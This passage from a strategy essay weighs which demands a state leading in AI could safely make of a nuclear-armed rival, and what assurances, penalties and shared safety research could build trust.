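A demand for fewer warheads would, if met, directly weaken the rival's second strike, although experts disagree about how much this matters. If the rival had 600 warheads, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, about 30 would survive. If it had cut its arsenal to 300, about 15 would. Winter-Levy says that most academics think either number would be devastating enough to deter an attack. But the American government has long favoured "damage limitation". It considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty, so it values being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons. A rival that knows this may suspect that a demand to cut its arsenal is preparation for war.

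AI makes the suspicion worse. If better surveillance reduced each warhead's chance of survival to 1 percent, only about six of the 600 would survive, or three of the 300. A rival that expects such an advance has reason to build more warheads.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting both sides' missile defences, which made it easier for each to trust that its missiles would get through. A rival might similarly accept some limit on its warheads in exchange for limits on the AI leader's interceptors. Such a deal would be considerably safer than a one-sided cap, though inspectors who counted mobile launchers might still learn where to find them.

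Disarmament and a change of government are the least safe demands because the rival's leaders could lose everything. If losing power would be as bad for them as nuclear war, Powell's formula implies that they should never give way. Winter-Levy likewise lists territory and regime survival among the issues too important for a nuclear-armed state to yield on. If the rival refused, the AI leader would have to fight or back down in public. Even a very large advantage might not get it the government it wanted, since the United States failed to impose its preferences in Vietnam and Afghanistan, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

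### What the leader could promise

The more a demand would weaken the rival, the more the rival has to trust the leader not to exploit that weakness. Threats make that trust harder to win, as the United States found with North Korea. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy. They want to keep a frightened rival from attacking first, and they don't attach the assurances to a demand. But an AI leader could offer the same assurances in exchange for a concession.

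Some of their proposals are diplomatic. In regular talks, American officials could explain their intentions, point to shared benefits such as curing diseases, and find out whether the other side believed them. Patell and Guest acknowledge that private assurances prove little, because an aggressive government could give them too.

Other proposals resemble Delaney's idea of AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. But users can often get a model to break its rules, and someone with its weights can cheaply retrain it. A foreign government would also have to verify that the United States had no secret models. A model that refused to help attack a country might still invent something that looked harmless but made an attack possible.

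Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over secret weapons and the use of force. The wording of such laws would matter. One earlier bill required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so a similar law might not cover it. Patell and Guest would also tighten the rule that lets the president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress.

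They concede that probably none of these measures would be enough by itself. An American promise would have to hold after the United States had become too strong for others to punish, and after new officials had taken office or the old ones had grown used to their power. Some measures could also cause alarm. If Congress passed special rules for secret AI weapons, other governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

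Goodwill gestures do not solve the problem, even when they require a sacrifice. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival, and any leader would lose 30 in a preventive war. A peaceful leader might give up 10 as a gesture of goodwill to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up the same 10 to gain time to win the 100, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but a penalty of 10 would still leave the aggressive leader with 90. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to cancel the gain, and public embarrassment is unlikely to hurt that much.

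Patell and Guest therefore discuss drastic ways to create larger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that switched themselves off in a rival's airspace, or a mechanism that disabled its own military data centres after an American first strike. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. It might also be able to take the chips back by force, and both sides would have reason to deceive the sensors that would trigger the shutdowns.

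An assurance does not need to be perfect if the rival is uncertain to begin with. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and a 40 percent chance that the leader would then use it against the rival. The rival then faces a 20 percent chance of disaster. If it would attack whenever that chance was above 15 percent, the leader could prevent the attack with an assurance that lowered the 40 percent to 25 percent, because the chance of disaster would fall to 12.5 percent.

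A modest improvement in trust like this could help win agreement to a shared limit on training. It would do little to persuade a state like North Korea to disarm, because its rulers would have to be almost certain that the AI leader would keep its word.

The leader can also offer something useful without asking for anything. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligent AI, so Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. But methods for controlling AI can also make it more useful, so sharing them might help the rival catch up.

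The new US–China dialogue might be a good place to start, because Bessent expects the two governments to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### Objections to asking for little

An AI leader that makes only modest demands may regret it after it loses its lead. The American nuclear monopoly does not show whether such restraint is a mistake, because nobody knows whether Truman could have gained more by threatening Moscow openly.

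A leader can use a temporary lead well by asking the rival early not to build things it has not yet built. Getting a rival to keep AI out of its launch system would probably be easier than getting it to remove AI already installed. The leader can also offer better terms for a shared limit while it still has an advantage to give up.

The objection is stronger if superintelligence is as dangerous as Rendall and colleagues fear, because a brief chance to stop every other country's projects might then be worth a serious risk. They answer that racing for such a lead makes a disaster more likely, since both sides would neglect safety. This is a good reason not to race, but a weaker reason for a state already ahead not to use its lead.

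A rival can also call any interest vital, as Russia repeatedly did over Ukraine. The leader should therefore give more weight to what the rival has already sacrificed to protect an interest than to what it says about it. This test is not safe, because Western governments learned how serious Russia's warnings were partly by ignoring them. It is also less helpful for AI, because a state may sincerely claim that AI is essential to its survival even if it has spent little on AI so far, and nobody can yet show that the claim is wrong.

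Finally, a safe demand may be too small to matter. The border talks of 1969 settled very little, and Russia's pauses in its attacks did not end the war in Ukraine. But a demand can be worth much more to the side making it than it takes from the rival. Khrushchev kept his ally when he removed the missiles from Cuba, and their removal was worth a great deal to Kennedy. An AI leader should look for similar demands, such as one for prompt warning of a serious AI accident.

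Such warnings would not stop a rival from building superintelligence, though, and neither would an end to the theft of model weights. The only fairly safe demand that might do so is a limit on training, which the leader would have to accept too.
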